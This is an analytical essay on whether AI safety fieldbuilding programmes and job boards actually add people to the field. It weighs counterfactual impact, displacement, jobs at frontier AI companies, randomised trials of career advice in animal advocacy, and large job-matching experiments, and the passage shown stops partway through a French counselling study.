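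Even so, the main conclusion holds up quite well. BlueDot has a team of seven. Suppose each of them would otherwise have spent a whole career on AI safety work worth 1. If every additional entrant is worth 0.6 after the deductions, BlueDot needs only 12 of them to make up for the loss, so the courses would have to make people just over 1% more likely to join. If BlueDot's staff are five times as productive as the average recruit, the figure is about 6%. This estimate leaves out money and the facilitators' time, but there is plenty of room for error. A value per recruit close to zero or below it would overturn the conclusion, since then no number of recruits would be enough.

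Estimates like this also can't simply be added together. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, told Bergal that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. He also credited personal grants, people he met in the Bay Area, and Apollo's first donors. If he needed all four, each made the difference, but adding up their contributions would count Apollo four times. Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and it attributes a large fraction of these careers mainly to its own work. It notes that many of the 80 had dealt with no other programme, which makes double counting them less likely.

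### Jobs at companies that build AI

So far v has been positive. But some people who enter AI safety end up at companies trying to build more powerful AI, where their work may make matters worse. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) concludes that the overwhelming majority of jobs at the leading companies probably speed up AI development. These include jobs in sales, human resources and operations, which help the company succeed, as well as work on capabilities (what AI systems can do). The article advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they have great confidence in the company and its leaders.

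It makes exceptions for safety research, some governance work, designing policies for releasing models safely, and information security. But even safety research can speed up AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models easier to control but also more useful and so more profitable. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, and that a faster but unusually careful company might do some good by staying ahead of reckless ones.

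80,000 Hours thinks it is a weak excuse for taking a harmful job to say that someone else would do it otherwise. The formula gives the excuse some support. If a person's work is worth −1 and the next candidate's would have been worth −0.8, her net effect is −0.2, which is less harmful than −1 but still harmful. However, a job offer is evidence that she would do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent. 80,000 Hours gives much the same reasons for thinking that a good recruit matters to a safety organisation, so it would be inconsistent to accept them only when the work is good.

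### The dispute over OpenAI's vacancies

80,000 Hours lists some jobs at these companies on its job board. It used to defend including some non-safety jobs on the grounds that people would gain experience and connections. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* criticized some of the OpenAI and Anthropic listings because they seemed to be for lobbying or engineering support.

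The argument became more heated in 2024. In the spring, several senior safety staff left OpenAI, reportedly because it hadn't given them computing power that it had publicly promised. It also emerged that OpenAI had used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. In July, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve help with recruitment. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but thought they would need unusual judgement and a clear plan for dealing with the company, neither of which a public job board can select for.

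The board's manager replied that the board endorses the roles it lists, not the companies offering them. Staff had already limited the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The manager had lost confidence in OpenAI's priorities too, but argued that even a reckless company should have good security, because it would be worse if its models leaked to competitors. The manager also didn't expect OpenAI's descriptions of its safety teams to be straightforward lies. The manager would reconsider listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research for about a year or made safety less central to its goals.

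Raemon thought this was too trusting, because OpenAI had broken promises and a company can call almost any work on its products "alignment". Another commenter questioned whom the listings were for, since anyone qualified for a safety job at OpenAI has already heard of the company. The board is more likely to influence someone who has doubts about OpenAI and takes the listing as a sign that the job is a good one. If so, the people it adds are mostly relying on its judgement rather than learning about an employer they didn't know. The commenter accepted that this objection is weaker for security jobs, because a security engineer might never have considered an AI company.

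Someone else argued that OpenAI would fill the posts anyway, so it was better for people who cared about safety to hold them. Raemon answered that such people seemed to have had little influence there. Neither side could settle this from outside the company, and the agreements not to criticise OpenAI had made it harder to find out.

The board kept the listings but changed their notice. It had said that 80,000 Hours "recommends" certain positions at OpenAI. The new version said that it "posts" them, and warned of concerns about doing harm and about OpenAI's treatment of employees. Staff have also said that they don't list capabilities jobs at the leading AI companies. In its current guidance, 80,000 Hours advises against nearly all jobs that do serious harm directly, even for someone who hopes to achieve a greater good that way. It says that another role at a harmful organisation may be worth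 taking if it is significantly better than the alternatives. It sets this condition because the employee might absorb the employer's values or seem to approve of its work. The rule is sensible, but staff often have to apply it to job adverts that the companies wrote.

### Whether safety workers help AI companies move faster

Keeping capabilities jobs off a job board doesn't stop people from taking them later. A commenter on Bergal's post answered this worry with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a training programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would still improve, from 10:1 to 7:1.

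The real proportion seems to be much smaller. The same commenter cited an analysis of former MATS fellows in which 49% were working or interning on alignment or related research, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. That is about three people in capabilities for every hundred in safety, not counting the independent researchers. Someone at MATS later commented that the ratio was eight safety jobs to one in capabilities, or about twelve capabilities jobs for every hundred in safety. The later figure is less reassuring, though the two may be based on different definitions.

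This person also guessed that one typical new safety researcher could offset ten, or a hundred, new capabilities researchers. At the lower figure, eight people in safety would offset 80 in capabilities, so losing one person to capabilities would hardly matter. Most of the disagreement is about how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher can offset, which nobody has measured. Another commenter objected that "safety" was too broad a label, because some research makes today's models behave better without helping to control much more capable ones, and it might do more harm than good by helping companies move faster.

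The same dispute came up in 2026 under Kairos's funding announcement. A commenter asked how Kairos would make sure its trainees' work doesn't let AI companies move faster, arguing that if the main obstacle to safety is political, better technical work might let companies build more powerful systems sooner. Someone who runs a university AI safety group replied that Kairos screens for people who care about making AI go well and helps them into policy as well as research. The organizer added that training one safety researcher would probably be worth it even if Kairos accidentally trained one capabilities researcher too, because far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities.

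The first commenter was not satisfied, and asked the other to imagine that AI progress at its current speed requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and that many people want the capabilities jobs because they pay so well. The commenter then asked whether training equal numbers of both kinds of researcher would speed AI up or slow it down.

If companies can't manage with fewer safety staff, training more safety researchers speeds AI up. Each new one allows companies to employ nine more people on capabilities, and there is no shortage of applicants. This would be true even if Kairos trained only safety researchers. But if companies would go ahead with fewer safety staff, an extra safety researcher mainly makes their systems safer. The reply about neglectedness is about the balance between safety and capabilities staff, while the objection is about speed, so both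 could be right. AI might arrive sooner and with a larger share of people working to make it safe. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the lost time matters.

The commenter thought a good answer would include a serious programme to encourage people to leave jobs once they believed their work was making things worse, and doubted the field had a good record on this. 80,000 Hours tells people at AI companies to be ready to quit and to keep friends outside the company, and warns that high pay makes leaving hard.

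The broadest version of the objection is that efforts to recruit people to reduce extreme risks helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, that harm might outweigh everything else on the list. Bergal replied that anyone who blames fieldbuilding for the companies should also credit it with the movement that warns about them. She suspects that without fieldbuilding the world would have gained little time and understood the danger less. She also expects any future effect on the speed of AI development to be smaller, because AI now attracts enormous investment from people with no interest in safety. This prediction is more convincing than her account of the past, which depends on guessing what would have happened in a very different world.

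### Advice that doesn't suit the person

A career change can be good for AI safety but bad for the person who makes it, or bad for both. *The career and the community* (2019) describes how effective altruists once spread the message that important work was "talent-constrained". Employers wanted particular skills, not more applicants, but many talented people, particularly recent graduates without much experience, thought organisations needed them. They couldn't find jobs in the movement and became disillusioned.

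80,000 Hours accepts that fieldbuilders may push people towards work that does less good than their other options, or put them off AI safety with advice that doesn't suit them. The most capable people may be the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives. But 80,000 Hours considers these outcomes much rarer than the good ones. It argues that most fieldbuilding only prompts people to think more carefully about their careers, and that people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them.

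This is probably true of somebody with ten years' experience who knows what she is good at. It is less reassuring for a student who has never had a full-time job and is talking to an adviser from a well-known organisation. The graduates in 2019 seem to have noticed only after they had applied. 80,000 Hours also admits that people who don't get involved are hard to survey, and they are the ones most likely to have had bad advice.

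Steering has recently become more forceful. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board stopped listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager explains that rapid progress in AI has created an "all-hands-on-deck situation", and that experienced people would do significantly more good working on AI. The board still lists junior roles in those other areas, partly in the hope that people will learn skills there and later use them in work on AI. Charities in those areas could therefore train new recruits who then leave to work on AI.

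The manager considers the objection that some people's best opportunities lie outside AI, and replies that fit usually depends on the type of role rather than the cause, since every area needs operations and communications staff. This is true for an accountant, but less so for someone who has spent fifteen years getting vaccines to rural clinics, because her contacts and local knowledge would be of little use at an AI institute. Her o is high, and how high depends on how one compares saving lives now with reducing a risk from AI. The manager concedes that 80,000 Hours could be wrong about this and links to other job boards. The change may not affect many users, since about 88% of them already clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to AI.

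A commenter on Bergal's post had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their background or interests. Somebody familiar with Kairos replied that AI safety needs many kinds of people, and gave the example of two doctors they knew with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI. The same person conceded that switching to AI safety makes no sense for some people. Kairos has tried to word its decision emails so that applicants who might do better elsewhere consider other options, without discouraging those who would read too much into one rejection.

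Bad advice mostly hurts the person who takes it. Kairos reports that many more people are now leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety, and calls these moves highly risky. Another commenter suggested that Bergal's team could insure people it encourages to try fieldbuilding, paying them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they fail and can't find another decent job. The commenter expected few claims, because most of these people would soon find work. If so, the insurance would be cheap, and a funder confident in its advice should be willing to offer it.

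## What studies of career advice and training show

A randomised trial is the best way to estimate how many people a platform influences. If the platform chooses at random which applicants to help, those it helps should be similar to those it doesn't, so a large enough difference between the two groups later is probably due to the help.

Nobody seems to have run a trial of whether career advice or training leads people to enter AI safety. The closest evidence comes from Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work improving the lives of animals. It ran one trial of career advice calls and another of an online course.

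### Two trials in animal advocacy

The calls lasted about an hour and were similar in style to those at 80,000 Hours. The course lasted about nine weeks, covered animal advocacy, effective altruism and career strategy, and ended with help making a career plan. Staff registered the design of both trials in advance, which makes it harder to change the definition of success afterwards. For each service, they invited a random half of the applicants and sent the other half an email apologising that they couldn't provide it.

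Staff invited 68 of 134 applicants to a call, and 62 had one. They invited 161 of 321 applicants to the course. Of those invited, 120 completed at least a tenth of it and 42 completed all of it. The main analysis included everyone who was invited and gave usable answers, even if they never took up the offer. This is sensible because people who finish a nine-week course were probably keener than the rest before it began.

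Six months after they applied, people in both groups answered questions about their attitudes, career plans, career-related behaviour (such as applying for jobs) and how much good they expected to do. Those invited to a call scored 1.05 points higher than the control group on behaviour and 0.48 points higher on expected good. Those invited to the course scored 0.67 points higher on career plans. Neither service seemed to change attitudes. Each outcome had its own scale, so a bigger difference in points doesn't necessarily mean a bigger effect.

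The difference in behaviour came mostly from several actions, each taken by about one in ten more people, including finding a new role in which they thought they could help animals. The difference in career plans was roughly equivalent to two in ten more people making a small change to their long-term plans and one or two in ten more making a small change to the job they would apply for next. Animal Advocacy Careers warned readers not to take these details literally, because few of the differences were statistically significant, meaning so large that chance alone would rarely produce them.

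Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then reanalysed the data using different methods and found effects of a similar size, but none was significant. Animal Advocacy Careers ran further analyses and was somewhat reassured that the services had caused the differences. However, it had measured four outcomes in each of two trials. If those eight outcomes were independent and neither service had any effect, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result.

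The lack of significant results isn't good evidence that the services don't work, because the trials were too small. Suppose 10% of people find a relevant job without help and 15% find one with it. A trial the size of the one on calls would have only about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference, and one the size of the course trial would have about a 27% chance.

### People who stopped answering

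A more serious problem is that many people never completed the second survey, and more of them were in the control groups. David Reinstein, an economist who had given feedback on the studies, commented that he would have been more tentative about the results for this reason. He also recalled that the people who remained in the two groups differed in ways the services couldn't have caused, which suggests that people did not drop out at random.

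An invented example shows how this can make a service look effective when it isn't. Suppose each group has 100 people and 20 in each find a new job, so the service has made no difference. In the invited group, 80 people reply, including all 20 with new jobs. In the control group, only 50 reply. Twelve of the 20 with new jobs don't, because they see no reason to help an organisation that turned them away. Among those who reply, 25% of the invited group and 16% of the control group have new jobs, although the true figure is 20% in both.

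Reinstein mentioned Lee bounds, a statistical method for working out how far wrong such a comparison could be. The method removes replies from the group with the higher response rate until the rates match, and calculates the result in the two extreme cases. In the example, that means removing 30 of the invited group's 80 replies. If those 30 include everyone with a new job, the share with a new job becomes 0%. If they include no one with a new job, it becomes 20 out of 50, or 40%. The effect could therefore be anything from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 24. Reinstein warned that the range is usually very wide when many people drop out.

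Animal Advocacy Careers also used LinkedIn to compare people's roles when they applied with their roles in the summer of 2021, seven and a half to thirteen months later. Staff thought the results were promising for both services. Because the comparison didn't depend on survey replies, it didn't lose people who failed to respond, and nobody had a chance to flatter the organisation that had helped them. But staff had to judge which roles counted as progress, and the follow-up was probably too short for most people to carry out their plans. Reinstein wanted the method taken further, with ratings from an outsider who didn't know which group each person had been in.

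### Counting placements after the trials

The trials also did not settle which service was more cost-effective. The calls took staff about three and a half times as long per applicant as the course, so Animal Advocacy Careers guessed that the course was slightly more cost-effective. Reinstein thought the evidence was too weak to say much about this, partly because different kinds of people had applied for each service. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Program 1 achievements* (2022) gave a firmer estimate that calls open to any applicant were about half as cost-effective as the course for a given amount of staff time.

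Later figures favour the calls over the course. Charity Entrepreneurship, which had helped to found Animal Advocacy Careers, published a review of it that took about eighty hours in the autumn of 2023. By then, the adjusted cost per placement was $3,056 for the calls and $6,335 for the course. But Animal Advocacy Careers had also begun to limit the calls to very promising people, which may be the only reason they had become better value.

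These adjustments are an attempt to estimate a service's effect without a control group. Staff look for people who used the service and then found a job, interview as many as they can, and ask what would have happened without it. Two people then score each case for how much difference the service made and how important the job is. One law graduate, for example, first heard of her future employer when she saw the vacancy on the Animal Advocacy Careers job board. She later saw a contact share the same vacancy, but only after she had gone through the whole application process. Without the board, she might still have applied, or she might have been too late. The scorers have to decide how likely each is.

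The adjustments greatly reduce the placement figures. Charity Entrepreneurship reports that 85 placements between 2019 and 2023 fell to 39.9 after adjustment. The course's figure fell from 31.9 to 8.4, and the calls' figure fell from 22.1 to 14.6, so the course looks more successful than the calls only before the adjustments. The adjusted figures aren't counts of additional entrants, because a placement can also lose value if the job seems unimportant.

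The organisation values each adjusted placement at $37,500. It assumes that a recruit is at least 10% better than the next candidate, earns $50,000 a year and stays for seven and a half years. The comparison with the next candidate makes some allowance for displacement, but the result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If recruits were only 5% better, each would be worth $18,750, barely more than the average cost of $17,644.

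The placements also give some reason to doubt the trial of the calls. About 22 known placements followed more than 300 individual and group calls, or roughly seven for every hundred calls. If the trial's survey was right, offering a call caused about ten more people in every hundred to find a new role. It would be surprising if the calls caused more placements than the total that followed them. The two figures may be compatible, because the survey used a looser definition of a suitable role and staff don't hear about every placement. But the true effect on jobs is probably smaller than one in ten.

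Some of the organisation's publicity was more confident than this evidence allows. When Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) announced a new round of the course, it described an "unusually strong body of evidence" that the course helps people to change plans and find relevant jobs. About 7% of earlier participants had started a paid job in animal advocacy within six months, though the organisation acknowledged that some would have done so anyway. The survey difference it reported for the course was mainly in people's plans, and Rethink Priorities did not find even that significant, though the evidence may well be strong by the standards of online courses.

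### How much carries over to AI safety

The calls were much like those from 80,000 Hours, and many of the applicants already knew about effective altruism. So it is reasonable to expect similar kinds of effect, such as people having more conversations about their careers or applying for different jobs, though not necessarily effects of the same size.

The trial was open to anyone who applied, while 80,000 Hours gives a call to about one applicant in seven. This selection might make advice more useful, because more of the people advised could get a job in the field, or less useful, because they are more likely to find one without help.

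AI safety also pays far better at the top end than animal charities do and has been in the news much more, so a talented engineer is more likely to hear about it anyway. But employers with more money can create jobs for more of the people who decide to switch. Many newcomers to AI safety start with a research fellowship, and they might still be waiting to hear whether they got in when they are surveyed after six months.

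General research on career advice doesn't help much here. Charity Entrepreneurship cites a 2023 meta-analysis of nine studies with 1,433 participants, which found that career guidance had a moderate to large effect on school pupils' career-related skills, knowledge and beliefs. Those effects don't show that guidance changes which jobs people take, and results for pupils may not apply to people in mid-career. The trials in animal advocacy are still the better guide, and they offer only weak evidence that advice does some good.

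### How AI safety programmes estimate their effects

Without control groups, the best evaluations in AI safety are those where someone investigates what each person would otherwise have done. 80,000 Hours described a fairly careful system in the notes to its annual review for 2018. The organisation counted people who said they had changed their career plans because of its work and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then gave each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much more good it would do. They could also give negative points. For the most valuable changes, they interviewed the person and asked relevant organisations and donors to estimate the value. Staff lowered the rating if the person didn't follow through.

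This system relied on people reporting that 80,000 Hours had changed their plans. It would miss anyone who had forgotten which article first interested them, and most people whom bad advice had put off. The total also depended heavily on a few judgements. The single change worth 1,000 points counted for as much as a hundred changes worth 10, so a mistake in scoring one person could outweigh careful scoring of many others.

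Even a convincing case of advice changing someone's path can be hard to classify. Caleb, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government, took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University after getting advice. He put the chance that he would have been on that path without 80,000 Hours at less than 50%. But he was already committed to reducing existential risk, and his most likely alternative was a less prestigious course in New Zealand with the same aim. He therefore isn't an additional entrant, though he may be a good example of better allocation.

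80,000 Hours also recognised that its system can give too little credit, the opposite of counting Apollo Research four times. If two groups help Sally and either one's help would have been enough, neither gets any credit, even though she wouldn't have changed career without at least one of them. 80,000 Hours said it hadn't found a better system. The more recent figure of 76% for advisees who changed their plans is much weaker evidence, because it comes only from their own reports. 80,000 Hours adds that 95% would recommend the service, but they could have enjoyed the conversation without changing what they did.

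Kairos used its programme records to identify roughly 80 past participants now in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for where participants now worked, and staff checked each case by hand. The count leaves out people in part-time jobs and at employers Kairos thought less relevant, and the search may have missed people with little about them online. Kairos therefore calls the figure conservative, which is fair if it is read as a count of people in these jobs.

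The number of people who owe their jobs to Kairos is less certain. Kairos points out that it reaches people early and surveys them before and after its programmes. Someone who has dealt only with Kairos can't have been recruited by another programme, but she might have entered the field anyway because she was already worried about AI. Her interest might also have grown between the two surveys without Kairos's help. Without surveys of similar people who didn't take part, it is impossible to tell whether Kairos made the difference.

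### The 2023 survey of influences

Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were already in or close to the field. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal reports the results for the 329 people who took part in 2023. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers, without being given options to choose from. About 60% listed a programme or organisation that her team was funding. The most common answers were university groups (82 people) and 80,000 Hours (66). The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was listed by 37.

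The open question is a strength because respondents were free to give answers such as "my partner", and some did. But Bergal's team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do fieldbuilding themselves. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was running the survey, which may have made them think of projects it funds. Bergal acknowledges both problems and says her team tries to correct for them.

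Even honest answers wouldn't show how effective each programme was, because the survey has no data on how many people each one reached. It would be impressive for 82 people to credit the university groups if those groups had 1,000 members between them, but much less so if they had 20,000, because a few people in any group that large would probably have gone into AI safety anyway.

The results are also out of date, because they mostly concern what influenced people between 2020 and 2022, when far more people found AI safety through effective altruism than do now. Only six respondents listed MATS, but that is poor evidence about MATS today, because the program was new then and fellowships have since become the usual way for researchers to enter the field. The survey gives good reason to think that some deliberate efforts changed some careers, but it isn't enough to estimate how many people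 a job board or an adviser adds to the field in 2026.

### Why a high placement rate can mislead

The weakest evidence about a programme's effect is the share of former participants who now have jobs in the field, although it is the figure that programmes most often quote. The 80% that MATS reports is an example, as is the 10% of its alumni who, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, founded their own organisations. Both figures leave out everyone MATS turned down, and on their own they contain no estimate of what the fellows would have done otherwise. (Zurek adds that a 2024 report from MATS points to a significant counterfactual effect.)

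Suppose a fellowship chooses 30 people from 1,000 applicants, and 24 of them go on to work in AI safety. Because it chose the most able and committed applicants, 21 of the 24 would have entered the field anyway, so the fellowship has added three people. Now suppose an evening course takes 30 people who are mildly curious about AI. Nine of them enter the field, and three of those would have done so anyway. The course has added six people, twice as many as the fellowship, even though its placement rate is 30% and the fellowship's is 80%.

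Comparing the fellows with rejected applicants doesn't solve this. If 15% of the rejected applicants get into the field, there is a gap of 65 percentage points between them and the fellows. It has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the fellowship + gap there would have been anyway

In the example, 70% of the fellows would have entered the field without the fellowship, so the gap would have been 55 points anyway and the fellowship's effect is only 10 points. The better a programme is at choosing people who will succeed, the larger the part of the gap that comes from selection rather than from its teaching or contacts.

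Zurek makes a similar point about programmes that admit less committed people. Fewer of them may stay in AI safety, but the programme has more room to change what they do. This doesn't mean that fellowships should look for reluctant applicants, because the fellowship may have had benefits that can't be worked out from the 80%. The three people it added might be outstanding, and it might have made the other 21 better at their work or got them started a year earlier.

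BlueDot's placement total has the same weakness, since the 10% effect attributed to its courses is a guess.

Surveys of people's intentions are weaker evidence still. AI safety surveys often reach people who have just finished a course, before anyone can know whether it worked. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes 61 people's plans after AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. The vast majority intended to look for a job, internship or fellowship. They may have intended to do that before they started the course, and many will not have found one. According to the paper, none of the studies it covers is a randomised trial.

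A comment under the same article is more useful to anyone running a matching platform. Linda, who had worked on a separate survey for the nonprofit AI Safety Support, recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted some kind of help that already existed but that they didn't know about. She couldn't remember the share more precisely, and the survey dates from early 2021. If many people are still unaware of the help available, telling them about it could make a difference and would be fairly cheap to test.

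### What an adequate trial would need

The size of a trial depends on how many people would enter the field without help and how big an effect its designers want to be able to detect. The usual approximation is:

people in each group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the share who would enter without the service and q is the share who would enter with it. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The test has a 5% chance of giving a significant result if the service does nothing, and an 80% chance (80% power) if the service has the effect the study is designed to detect.

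For a service that raises entry from 10% to 15%, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, and the difference squared is 0.0025. The trial therefore needs about 680 people in each group, or nearly 1,370 altogether, which is ten times as many as in the trial of advice calls.

| Enter without the service | Enter with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
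| 10% | 13% | 1,770 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 70% | 80% | 290 |

Small effects can only be detected in large trials. If a course raises entry by five percentage points among people who take it, but only 60% of those invited take it, the difference between the groups falls to three points and the trial needs about 1,770 people in each. Missing data also raises the number needed. If a fifth of people can't be traced, a trial that needs 680 people in each group has to start with 850, and the extra people help only if those who go missing are similar in both groups.

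The larger services could run a trial of this size. 80,000 Hours held 1,317 advice calls in 2024, so 680 calls would take about half a year. SPAR expects to accept well over 500 people in its current round. If it set aside 250 places in each round for a trial, it would need three rounds. A fellowship with 30 places would need ten rounds to detect a rise from 70% to 80%, even if every place were part of the trial, so small fellowships would have to run a trial together. A job board can't easily exclude people, but its staff could choose at random which users get a personal list of recommended vacancies. That trial would need thousands of users, because few people who look at a job board in a given month go on to join the field.

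### Choosing at random among borderline applicants

A programme could use a lottery to fill only some of its places. Staff could accept the strongest applicants and reject the weakest as usual, then choose at random among those they can't confidently rank. They would help just as many people as before. They would also lose little by not using their own judgement for this group, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even the best assessment methods are only moderately good at predicting job performance.

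The result would apply to borderline applicants and not to the best ones, which limits its usefulness if a few exceptional people do most of the good. But a funder deciding whether to pay for another hundred places should care most about borderline applicants, because they would fill those places.

The obvious ethical objection to a lottery is that it denies people help for the sake of research. This objection is weak when a service already turns most people away, but stronger for an online course, which can take another student at almost no cost. Animal Advocacy Careers had too few sign-ups for its course in 2022, so a control group would have meant turning away people it wanted. The organization also said that its trials were part of the reason it had helped so few people by the time it published the results. Staff could put the control group on a waiting list instead, but the comparison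 ends once those people start the course. According to Charity Entrepreneurship, Animal Advocacy Careers expects its work to take between six months and two years to produce measurable results, which is a long time to keep people waiting for a nine-week course.

People who expect AGI within a few years may think a two-year trial takes too long. The programme may also have changed by the time the results arrive. These are good reasons to limit trials to the services that cost the most or reach the most people, and not to test small experimental programmes. They are weaker reasons for never running a trial, given how much Coefficient Giving spends on fieldbuilding.

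Staff would also need to be honest with applicants about the random selection. Someone who gets an ordinary rejection may conclude that she isn't suited to AI safety, when chance decided the result. She has less reason to give up if staff explain on the application form that some places will be decided by chance, and tell her in the rejection email that she was in that group. This might be kinder than the present system, but it could also make her more likely to apply elsewhere, which would change the outcome the trial is meant to measure.

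Many rejected applicants would find help from another programme. Zurek reports that programmes sometimes recommend rejected candidates to each other, and she would like them to do so more often. A trial would therefore compare one programme with the alternatives rather than with no help. If the difference were small, the programme might still be good, but the field could manage without it.

People in the control group have little reason to answer surveys, as the trials in animal advocacy showed. Reinstein suggested paying people generously to reply, or limiting a trial to people with LinkedIn profiles. Kairos has already used an AI agent to find out where its past participants work, and could do the same for applicants it turned down. It also hopes its Talent Commons database will eventually be used to track the effects of fieldbuilding programmes. The database would make follow-up much cheaper,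 as long as it also includes the people turned away and they agree to this use of their data.

A trial that assigns individuals at random can't measure displacement, which happens when people who get help take jobs that others would have got. Displacement can make the results look better than they are. Suppose twenty equally good applicants want ten jobs and half of them get advice. Without advice, each half would get about five jobs. If the advised half get six, the others get four. The trial then shows a difference of two jobs, although employers have hired ten people either way.

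## What job-matching experiments show

Economists have measured displacement in ordinary labour markets by randomising places as well as people. A public employment agency can enrol tens or even hundreds of thousands of jobseekers in a trial and use official records to see who found work. No AI safety platform seems to have tried anything similar, so these trials are the best guide to how much a matching service can achieve.

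Advice may change where people apply, whether they find jobs, and how many people have jobs in total, but an effect on one doesn't guarantee an effect on the next. Someone may send better applications and still get no offers, or get a job that another applicant would otherwise have had.

### Where people apply

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, tested whether jobseekers would consider a wider range of work if a website suggested it. They invited 300 people to search for real jobs in a computer room once a week for twelve weeks. For the first three weeks, everyone used their own search terms. The site then used labour market data to show half of them other occupations that might suit them, along with vacancies in those occupations. These people considered a wider range of jobs and got more interviews.

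It is less clear whether they got more jobs. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, published a case study of what appears to be the same trial. The extra interviews were for jobs with similar average wages. The estimated effect on finding a job was negative but not statistically significant, and many people had dropped out. Even without dropouts, the trial was too small to settle the question. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who find a job.

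*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger trial in Denmark, which included all 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment benefit on 17 March 2019. They had to log in to a government website at least once a week, so most of those given advice there probably saw it. One group saw how many vacancies there were within 50 kilometres in the occupations listed on their profiles. A second group saw up to three related occupations that unemployed people with similar profiles had often moved into. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the website.

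The advice changed people's applications slightly. In the control group, 26.5% of applications went to occupations that the site would have recommended. Recommendations raised this share by 0.6 percentage points over the first four weeks, or about one application in 160. With vacancy counts, people instead sent slightly more of their applications to occupations they had already listed. Both kinds of advice led people towards occupations with 7–8% more vacancies per jobseeker.

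In a field experiment, Bana and Boudreau found that people were less interested in an opportunity, on average, if they knew an algorithm had recommended it. The effect varied with the subject they had trained in. Some people may distrust algorithms, and others may reasonably suspect that many rivals received the same recommendation.

### Whether they find jobs

*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial, which took place in France. It tested a system that recommended employers who seemed likely to be hiring. The trial included about 800,000 jobseekers and 40,000 workplaces, and randomised both groups. The system was designed to maximise total employment, which discouraged sending everyone to the same few employers.

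Jobseekers sent slightly more applications to the recommended employers, and the rate at which they found short-term jobs rose by 1% in relative terms. If 20% would have found such a job anyway, the share would rise to 20.2%. A simple trial would need about 630,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, so even a trial this large may not give a very precise estimate.

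Applications to the recommended employers were about 2.7 times as successful as applications to the average employer. This suggests that the system chose employers well but had trouble getting people to apply to them. Some of the difference may also be because jobseekers could ignore recommendations that didn't suit them.

In *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon describes a similar trial he ran with Lena Hensvik and Roland Rathelot on Sweden's largest online job board. Their system learned from users' clicks which vacancies might interest each person, and it made 59 million recommendations. Jobseekers who received them were more likely to click on and apply for the recommended jobs, and their employment was 0.6% higher. Such a small effect may still be worthwhile because an extra recommendation costs almost nothing, but very little displacement would cancel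 it out.

Advice seems to be more useful to people who have been out of work for a long time. In *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, Belot, Kircher and Muller tested automated suggestions on a British job search site. The estimated effects on finding a stable job and reaching an earnings threshold were positive, but significant only among people who had searched at least once. Limiting the comparison to these people is fairly harmless if they had to search before seeing any suggestions, because then the suggestions couldn't have influenced who was included.

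Other results are less encouraging. Altmann and colleagues cite a trial in which encouraging jobseekers to use a private platform that gave personalised advice had no effect on employment. They also cite evidence that requiring unemployed people to search more widely may make them less likely to find a job.

*The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (Horton, 2017) studied matching from the employer's side. Some employers on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work, received the names of candidates who were relevant, able and available, which is much closer to headhunting than to a job board. Among employers with technical vacancies, those who received names filled 20% more of their vacancies than the control group (for example, 60 out of 100 instead of 50). The effect was largest for vacancies that Horton expected to attract few applicants.

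The people hired as a result were much like those employers recruited on their own, so the algorithm mostly seems to have saved employers time searching. Horton found no evidence that these hires crowded out other candidates. An absence of crowding out is plausible if many of the vacancies would otherwise have stayed empty. But the finding does not establish that nobody lost out, and a freelancer who accepts one job also has less time to work for other employers.

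### The French counselling experiment

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports on a trial designed to find out who lost out. It ran from 2007 to 2010 and included nearly 30,000 young graduates in 235 areas of France. They had all spent at least six months without finding stable work, and most were in their mid-twenties.

The French government paid private agencies to counsel graduates who were looking for work. Each client had her own adviser, who was supposed to meet her every week, look for suitable vacancies, and support her for six months after she started work. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per client: 25% when she enrolled, 40% when she found a job lasting at least six months, and 35% if she was still employed six months later. The agency earned the same amount even if she took a job that another graduate would otherwise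 have got.

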